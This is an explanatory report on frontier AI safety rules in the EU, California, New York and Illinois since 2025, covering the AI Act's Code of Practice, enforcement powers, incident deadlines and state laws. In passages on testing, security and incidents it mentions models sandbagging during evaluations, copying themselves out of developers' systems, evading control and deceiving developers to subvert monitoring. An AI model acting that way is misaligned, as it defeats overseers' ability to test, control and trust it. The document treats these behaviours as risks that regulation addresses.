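# Frontier AI safety rules in the EU and US states since 2025

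## The claim that China and the West traded places on AI safety

Frontier AI safety rules legally require companies that build the most capable AI models to look for ways a model could cause very large-scale harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. Companies must also tell the public or a regulator how they address those dangers. The European Union's rules took effect in 2025, and California, New York and Illinois passed theirs in 2025 and 2026. In the same two years, the US federal government turned away from AI safety as a policy aim, while China's leaders spoke in favor of it at international meetings. Several commentators concluded that China and the West had traded places on AI safety.

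### The claim and its premises

Stated for the West as a whole, this idea (the reversal claim, for short) has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Until the end of 2024 the West led the world on AI safety.
2. In 2025 the West dropped the subject.
3. China took it up.
4. China and the West therefore traded places.

At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China endorsed multilateral oversight. In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a 2026 prize essay in China Focus, Yaqi Li, a recent graduate in international relations, called this "a reversal of the roles each country played just two years earlier". *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026), a magazine feature from Shanghai's yearly AI conference, says that the world's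 AI researchers widely saw the United States as "the more responsible superpower" under President Biden, but that by July 2026 China seemed to have become the technology's "default steward". Basu (2026) is more measured, finding in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that "America's AI policy reversal" has reinforced Beijing's diplomatic rise.

In all three accounts, the United States is the country that changes sides. Li dates the change almost entirely by federal executive actions, beginning with President Trump's revocation of Biden's AI safety order on 20 January 2025. Extending the claim to "the West" includes the EU and the US states, whose record differs from that of the federal executive.

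The earlier American lead was also smaller than the claim implies. According to the magazine feature, Biden's officials came to a 2024 meeting with China in Geneva ready to discuss the gravest risks of advanced AI, but the Chinese side steered the talks to US export controls. Biden left office with one non-binding understanding, that humans would keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The US had led mostly by raising the subject. The West relied on voluntary measures, with the major exception of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024.

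Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). The plan's thirteen points ranged from safety to data centres, and it came with a proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed the new institution. Two months later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Within China, concern about AI safety predates 2025. In 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry called for AI to be "always under human control", though the Carnegie Endowment (2024) cautions that this was soft law from a single ministry. In September 2026 the government's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 explicitly added loss of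 control to the risks it covers, and officials have announced plans for legislation on the full life cycle of AI, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). China's binding rules for companies lag behind its diplomacy and these policy documents. The magazine feature's reporter calls the regulations inadequate because they deal mainly with harm to consumers, children and businesses. Thorbecke cites a count of 857 model releases since 2021, of which only 3.6% came with a safety report from the developer.

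The claim matters in Washington because it bears on a common argument against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the argument that a government should constrain its own developers as little as possible because the decisive aim is to reach the most advanced AI before its adversaries do. A popular version holds that America need not care about AI safety because China does not. Brian Tse calls this flawed logic in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* Tse is not a neutral observer, since he runs Concordia AI, a Beijing-registered enterprise that advised the Shanghai conference on AI governance in 2025. But the popular version fails if China has taken up AI safety, whether or not the West has dropped it.

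Other observers in 2026 divided the sides differently. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) described only the White House and its allies as favouring acceleration without ground rules. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026), a Euronews report, cast the West as the cautious party, citing employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories who wanted Washington to help control the pace of AI development. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), a newsletter of the Special Competitive Studies Project, described both governments as opposed to restraint. When Xi Jinping visited Washington that September, he and Trump agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow development, and Beijing's foreign ministry dismissed an American proposal to do so as "fearmongering".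 According to Thorbecke, their November meeting in Shenzhen produced a mention of "joint guardrails" from Trump but no details.

These writers disagree partly because they look at different evidence: UN speeches, employee petitions and summit communiqués. Laws are stronger evidence because a developer has to change its conduct to comply with them and a government has to follow a public procedure to repeal them.

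### Who can make binding rules

A change of US president does not by itself alter what AI developers must do under EU or California law. The EU's AI Act is a regulation, a form of law that the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt together and that applies directly in every member state. It binds any company that offers a model on the EU market, including American companies. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks and that other firms can build into their products. The office gained the power to enforce these makers' duties on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 is voluntary, but a company can follow it to show that it meets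 the Act's duties.

In American states, a statute needs a vote of the legislature and normally the governor's signature. California's legislature passed a strict AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder successor, SB 53, which the law firm Goodwin describes as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the nation. A state statute binds companies under the state's jurisdiction, and several of the leading developers have their headquarters in California, which gives its legislature unusually broad influence over AI developers.

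Congress can bind developers in all fifty states. A valid federal statute also overrides conflicting state law, an effect called preemption. The statute can set a ceiling, which forbids stricter state rules, or a floor, which allows them.

A president acting alone can do much less. An executive order directs federal agencies, and it reaches private companies only through powers Congress has already given those agencies. It cannot repeal a California statute, and the next president can revoke it on the first day in office, as Trump did with Biden's. Trump's own order on advanced AI, of 2 June 2026, stays within these limits. Tanner and colleagues describe a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, with an express statement that the order creates no licence or permit requirement. Presidents can also put indirect pressure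 on the states. Goodwin notes that in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told agencies with discretionary AI funds to limit a state's funding if its regulatory climate might make that funding less effective.

### Training computation as a legal measure

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Capability is hard to write into law because tests of it go out of date, companies can dispute the results, and nobody can run the tests before the model exists. Legislators therefore use the amount of arithmetic done to train the model as a proxy. They measure it in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single operation such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

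The figure is easy to estimate. In training, the computers adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, while the model works through an enormous body of text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, every parameter in use takes part in about six operations: two as the model makes its prediction and four as the computers work out how to correct it. Hence the usual approximation:

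training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 300 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text comes to 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens comes to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a frontier model ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. Of the two example models, the smaller would therefore be subject to the EU's extra duties but not California's, and the larger would be subject to both.

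Computation is a practical measure because a developer can calculate it from its own plans before training starts. Because so much computation is expensive, a high threshold also excludes most universities and small firms. But outsiders can only estimate the figure if the developer keeps it private. California's legislators seem to have recognized this problem. Goodwin reports that the state's Department of Technology must advise them every year on whether to change the definitions, and must consider how well developers can tell whether the law covers them and how well others can verify this.

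The deeper problem is that computation can be a poor measure of capability. Li writes that the Chinese company DeepSeek matched Western frontier performance in January 2025 at a fraction of the cost. If better methods achieve the same capability with less computation, a fixed threshold will miss models that lawmakers would have wanted to cover.

### Four senses of persistence

If Western governments dropped AI safety in 2025, their rules should have gone, or should survive only on paper. A rule can persist in four separate senses, each with its own test:

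- Legal force: is the rule still law, with no repeal and no court judgment against it?
- Content: does it still impose the duties it imposed at adoption, on the same companies and from the same date?
- Enforcement: has an authority used its powers under the rule against a particular company?
- Obedience: do the companies under the rule do what it requires?

The answers can differ for the same law. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce them, so companies that complied during that year did so without the threat of a fine from that office. In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, remained legally binding, but the new law removed part of their content and postponed them by 16 months, to December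 2027.

"Persistence" is also slightly misleading, because most of the rules did not exist when Trump took office in January 2025. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed her state's RAISE Act that December, and Illinois followed in July 2026. The AI Act is older, but the code that spells out its duties for the most capable models dates from July 2025. The newer rules mostly carried over a direction of policy from the Biden years, and sometimes a detail. For example, California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is the one Biden's order used for its reporting duty.

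Legislation passed after January 2025 needed majority support at the time, so it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the West had lost interest in AI safety. An older law would be weaker evidence, since it may remain in force simply because nobody has bothered to repeal it. But new laws are weaker evidence in another respect, because they have had little time to meet resistance. In early December 2026, SB 53 had been in effect for eleven months and the AI Office had held its enforcement powers for four.

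### Main events, July 2025 to December 2026

| Date | Government | Event |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | EU | The Commission publishes the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models |
| 23 July 2025 | US (federal) | The White House releases its AI Action Plan |
| 26 July 2025 | China | Li Qiang presents the Global AI Governance Action Plan |
| 2 August 2025 | EU | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
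| 29 September 2025 | California | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | US (federal) | Trump orders federal agencies to challenge state AI laws |
| December 2025 | New York | Hochul signs the RAISE Act |
| 1 January 2026 | California | SB 53 takes effect |
| 2 June 2026 | US (federal) | Trump signs the order on voluntary access to models before release |
| Summer 2026 | EU | The Digital Omnibus postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems |
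| July 2026 | China | 29 countries sign the agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization |
| July 2026 | Illinois | The governor signs the state's frontier AI law |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | The AI Office gains its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models |
| September 2026 | US and China | Trump and Xi agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| November 2026 | US and China | Trump and Xi discuss AI again in Shenzhen |
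| 2 December 2026 | EU | New bans apply to AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material |

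## What the EU code requires of the most capable models

The EU regulates the makers of the most capable models through a short binding text and a long voluntary one. The binding text is Article 55 of the AI Act. It applies to the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, usually the company that developed the model, and it contains four duties:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
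- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

This list leaves open who should run the tests, how much risk is too much, and how many days make a delay undue. The Code of Practice fills in those details. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover all general-purpose models, and a third chapter, on safety and security, covers the few with systemic risk. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and nine of them, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, are named on the safety chapter. In July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement to date of what the EU expects from frontier developers.

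### What a signature changes

Signing the code creates no new legal duty, and the European Commission says the code "does not impose obligations". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) notes that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A harmonised standard, a technical norm that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would give companies more protection, because Article 55 grants a presumption of conformity to those that follow one. Companies may rely on the code only until such a standard is published.

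Signing the code mainly changes how the AI Office supervises a company. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the code, the Commission will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments. A company that does not sign has to show by other adequate means that it complies with the AI Act, for instance with a gap analysis that compares its own measures with the code's. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Signatories can leave out a chapter, but then lose its benefits, and they can withdraw from the code at any time.

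The code gives signatories two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. A signatory that takes five days has broken its commitment, but the Commission can fine it only for infringing the Act, so the Commission would have to find that five days was an undue delay. A company that has not signed the code faces the same legal test, and would also have had to persuade the Commission beforehand that its own reporting procedure was adequate.

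### The framework

Suppose a company has signed the code and is training Heron, its first model above the EU's threshold, for release in Europe on 4 October 2027. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, so the company does this on 3 May.

It then has four weeks, until 31 May, to complete a Safety and Security Framework, its written account of how it manages systemic risk. A model closer to release could face an earlier deadline, because the framework must be final two weeks before the model reaches the market. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days.

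The core of the framework is a set of risk tiers, levels of danger that the company defines itself, along with the safeguards needed at each. The company must also estimate, if only as a range of dates, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It must describe whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decision to go ahead with a model. It must also choose points during development that trigger quick tests, such as a given amount of training computation. If Heron does unexpectedly well on one of these tests in June, the company may have to begin a fuller assessment then, months before release.

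The company reviews the framework at least once a year after release, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is failing. The review covers the framework's quality and whether staff have followed it.

### The risks a signatory must assess

Samwald and colleagues specify four risks that every signatory has to assess:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm: the model makes it significantly easier to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident significantly worse.
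- Loss of control: people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- Cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, for example by finding software flaws automatically.
- Harmful manipulation: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The company must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter's examples include major accidents, concentration of power and risks to animal welfare. The company may conclude that a risk on this longer list is not systemic in Heron's case, but it cannot drop any of the four mandatory risks.

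For each risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios showing how the harm could occur. One of Heron's scenarios might involve a small group with some laboratory training that asks the model for help whenever an attempt to grow a pathogen fails.

### Testing and external evaluators

The company next analyses each risk. It gathers background evidence, such as research literature and records of past incidents, and tests the model. It also works out how the model could lead to harm and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate" or "critical".

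The rules on testing are more demanding. A model can have abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal, so a careless test can make it look safer than it is. Testers must therefore draw out at least as much of Heron's ability as the people in the scenario could, if necessary by giving it tools or training it further. They must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability during a test. The testing team should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because testers learn little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refuses to discuss them. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days of testing appropriate for most risks and methods.

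Independent external evaluators must test the model in addition to the company's own staff. "Independent" means that they do not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and that the company does not control their conclusions. They must have expertise in the risk concerned and proper information security, and must agree to protect any confidential information they need to see.

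There are two exceptions. One applies when a company has searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. The company may then proceed without external tests, but it must treat their absence as additional uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and must not raise materially different risk scenarios. A company at the frontier will seldom be able to use this exception for its best model, which normally scores higher than the last one. The exception is fairly generous for lesser models, because any model on the market before the chapter's publication can serve as the reference, even if it never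 went through the code's assessment. The company must still know the reference model well enough and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

After release, unless the same exception applies, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to Heron's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Their access includes the chains of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer. The company chooses the evaluators but must publish its selection criteria. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on responsible testing, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

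### The decision to release

A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. It decides this by comparing the test results with its risk tiers. For the four specified risks, the tiers must be measurable, be defined at least partly by what a model can do, and include one that the model has not reached. The signatory must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and users can get around safeguards.

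If Heron passes the assessment for three of the risks but gives too much help in the pathogen scenario, the company must take whatever steps are necessary to make the risk acceptable before it proceeds. It can hold the model back or restrict its release. It must add safeguards and then repeat the identification of risks, the analysis and the decision. Samwald and colleagues list possible safeguards without prescribing any particular one. The company might remove dangerous material from the training data, filter the model's inputs and outputs, train the model to refuse certain requests, or give access at first only to vetted users. The safeguards it chooses must be robust enough against people who try to defeat them.

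This commitment is the strictest in the chapter, since it can stop a release, but it is also the most flexible, because the company decides how much risk is acceptable. The chapter sets no maximum probability of a catastrophe and no test score at which every company must stop. A developer willing to accept high risk could set its risk tiers to match, although it would have to justify them in writing to the AI Office.

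### Security against theft

A thief who copies a model's parameters can strip out its safeguards, so a signatory must also protect the model itself. The signatory sets a security goal, in which it specifies the attackers it intends to withstand. At a minimum, these include hostile insiders and outside groups with about ten experienced professionals, several months and up to €1 million. A company has to plan for state hackers only if it expects them to attack. Insiders include AI models as well as employees, because a model might copy itself out of the company's systems.

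For Heron, the company would encrypt the parameters, keep a register of every device that stores them, limit and check who can access them, and run the model in isolated environments. It can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. These duties end once the company publishes the parameters for download or securely deletes them. They do not apply to a model less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download.

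### The report to the AI Office

The company must give the AI Office a Model Report by the day it releases Heron. In the report, the company explains why it considers Heron's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. It describes how it built the model, how it intends the model to behave and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. It supplies the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that officials can judge the results themselves. It also includes any available reports from the external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

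The chapter does not require the AI Office to approve a model before release. The company can submit its report on the day it releases Heron, so officials may first read its reasoning when the public is already using the model. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company may take another 15 business days, in this case until 25 October, provided it sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. After that, it must update the report whenever something seriously undermines those reasons. It must normally update the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

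A company that signs the code has to publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office can ask for much more, including a detailed description of the model's architecture, and the company must keep that documentation for at least ten years after release.

### Responsibility inside the company

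Companies must assign responsibility for these decisions, which the chapter divides among four roles. A board committee or similar body oversees risk management. The executives in charge of research or products manage the risks their own work creates. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them and must not also run research or product development. An audit function checks the whole arrangement and reports to the board. A company that follows this model is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly, but companies may organize themselves differently. They must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Samwald and colleagues mention anonymous staff surveys and a policy of not retaliating against employees who take concerns about systemic risk to the authorities as signs of a healthy risk culture.

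### Serious incidents

Once Heron is on the market, the company has to watch for serious incidents, including in media reports and research papers. The time it has for a first report depends on the harm:

| Harm to which the model directly or indirectly led | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters or their removal by the model itself | 5 days |
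| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model contributed, which may be long after the event. Exceptional circumstances can excuse a late report.

If the company learns on 10 January 2028 that criminals used Heron to write software that permanently damaged a power station's controls, it must report this by 12 January to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response, but the analysis of the root cause can come later. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report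 within 60 days of its resolution. Samwald and colleagues write in the chapter's recitals that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

The AI Office promised that, until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. Those powers formally belong to the Commission. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, restates that the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models. National regulators therefore cannot enforce these duties.

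The European Commission can demand documents and information, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) defines the access the Commission can require, which may extend to the source code, the parameters and everything the company's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

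Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can request measures to mitigate a systemic risk if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which apply to general-purpose models generally, but oddly it doesn't mention Article 55, which includes the duty to report incidents. Read literally, this means a company that failed to report an incident would risk a fine, but the Commission would have no express power to request that it comply. Before the Commission requests any measure, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers commitments there to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding.

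The implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, also lets the Commission order interim measures where there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that a company has infringed the Act, and it can keep a model off the market. This is the closest the EU rules come to a power to block a release in advance, and officials can use it only if they know enough about the model in time.

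Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million maximum applies, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of it. The Commission can impose a fine for an intentional or negligent infringement of the Act, for false or missing information, for refusing access to a model or for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93. When it sets the amount, the Commission must take into account the commitments a company has made under the code.

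Before fining a company, the European Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission document *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with companies as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers available if talks are not enough. It adds that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", because those talks were already under way.

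Older models have longer to comply. A company that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into line with the Act.

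## What the California, New York and Illinois laws require

The three state laws on frontier AI are much shorter than the EU code and require less. California's came first. New York's legislators adopted most of its definitions and duties, and Illinois borrowed from both states and added a compulsory outside audit. All three laws apply to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. We assume that Heron is above the computation threshold, and that its developer counts as large and releases it in the United States and Europe on 4 October 2027.

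### Catastrophic risk in California

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It passed its final vote in the state Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Nearly every duty in it depends on the term "catastrophic risk", and the full definition is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two harms:

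- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it.

The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
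- it evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk doesn't count if it comes from information that people can already find in much the same form outside this general kind of AI model, or from lawful activity of the federal government. The risk of harm involving other software doesn't count either if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as a loss of property.

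This definition is much narrower than the EU code's definition of systemic risk. It leaves out manipulation of public opinion and threats to fundamental rights. The single-incident condition also seems to exclude harm that builds up slowly, such as thousands of separate frauds that together cost billions. The clause on cyberattacks applies only when the model acts more or less by itself, so it does not cover criminals who use Heron to write malicious software, however much damage they do. Heron's help with a pathogen, however, counts even if a person directs every step.

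### What a developer tells the public and the state

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects. It must set out the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the company applies, and how the company reviews those thresholds and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. It must also describe the company's internal governance, its response to incidents, its use of outside assessors, and its protection of unreleased models against theft. Finally, it must explain how the company draws on recognized standards, when it updates the framework, and how it manages risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

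The company reviews the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

The company must also publish a transparency report by the day of Heron's release. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on those uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can include all this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

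California always requires publication, while the EU code requires published summaries only in some cases, but the document California requires is less detailed than the one the EU's AI Office receives. The company may remove trade secrets and anything whose publication would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must normally describe what kind of material it has removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

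Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A company can use a powerful model in-house for months before release, for example to write its own software, so a report on release day comes too late to warn anyone about that period. Developers must send the summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and report to the office. The summaries are exempt from public records requests.

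Frontier developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is lawful if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

### Incidents in California

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has only 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The term covers four events:

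- someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, changes them or takes them, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

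The event involving deception is the only one on the list that counts even if nobody is harmed, and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Theft by itself is not on the list. If thieves copy Heron's parameters in 2027 and nobody is hurt, the company has five days to report the theft under the EU code but no duty to report it as an incident in California.

In the power station example, the EU code gave the company from 10 to 12 January 2028 to report the criminals' use of Heron, but California would probably require no report. The criminals directed the attack, so the model did not act without human oversight, and damage to a single power station might well stay below $1 billion. If Heron had carried out the attack by itself and caused $2 billion in damage, the company would have had until 25 January to report it under California law.

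From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. The definition of an incident is so narrow that a report listing none would be weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

### Whistleblowers and penalties in California

The state depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it, so the law also protects employees who raise concerns. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. It also may not use contracts to silence such an employee. A large developer must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the person who raised the concern every month. It must also share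 the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report.

Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of Heron's testing team qualifies, but a salesperson who overhears something about such a risk has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Contractors are not covered either. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, notes that late amendments removed them, so outside testers and auditors lack this protection.

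An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask the court for an immediate order and recover legal fees. The employee only has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

For other breaches, only the Attorney General can sue. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, misleads the public, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The law does not specify how to count violations, so months of ignoring a framework might count as one violation or many. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but the law sets no fine if they don't.

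### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Hochul approved the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature pass agreed changes, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed those changes, known as a chapter amendment, on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the result as the final version. The amendment repeals the December text, replaces it with one much closer to California's, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

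The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shares SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, its four kinds of incident and its ten subjects for the framework. A California developer describes how it "approaches" each subject, while a New York developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A New York court could reasonably expect more specific commitments because of this wording, though none has yet had to decide.

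New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's. A developer has 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. If Heron had attacked the power station by itself, its developer would have had to report the incident to New York by 13 January, twelve days before California's deadline. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

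New York also requires large developers to register. From January 2027, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without having a current disclosure statement and paying their share of the cost of running the scheme. A privately held company's statement must list everyone who has owned 5% or more of it at any time in the past five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more. Each company must also name three people to answer the state's questions, and renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially.

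Registration differs from a licence in that the act does not let officials refuse a complete statement on the grounds that they consider a model dangerous. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day, in addition to other penalties.

Companies register with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). It also receives incident reports and the quarterly summaries on internal use. Unlike in California, a company needs the office's agreement to submit its summaries on a different schedule.

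DIGIT can also make rules. Under the act, it may consider further duties to report or publish information, such as a duty to send frameworks to the office. No California agency has a comparable power. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, so any wider change to SB 53 needs another statute. New York's rulemaking clause mentions reporting and publication, but not technical safeguards. The state would therefore probably need new legislation to require an AI "kill switch", which Hochul has said it could do, as Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

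DIGIT may pass safety reports to other government bodies. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that DIGIT share them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would help states that have no reporting law and would otherwise learn of an incident from the news.

New York's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, these penalties apply only to large developers. The act expressly creates no right for private citizens to sue.

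New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower chapter, which is its main omission compared with California's law. It gives safety testers no equivalent of California's anonymous reporting channel or burden-of-proof rules, so they must rely on general employment law. This is a serious gap because the Act depends on companies to report on themselves, and employees are often the only people who can tell whether those reports are true. It may matter less for a developer with most of its safety staff in California.

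### The Illinois audit

Illinois requires outside checks on AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill still had broad support from Republicans in the state legislature. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists sponsors from both parties and records votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate.

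Most of the Illinois act resembles the California and New York laws. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) traces the whistleblower protections to California and the registration and fees to New York. In Illinois, developers must register every year and report incidents within 72 hours to both the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Summaries in their transparency reports must be machine-readable, so that claims about their models are easier to verify.

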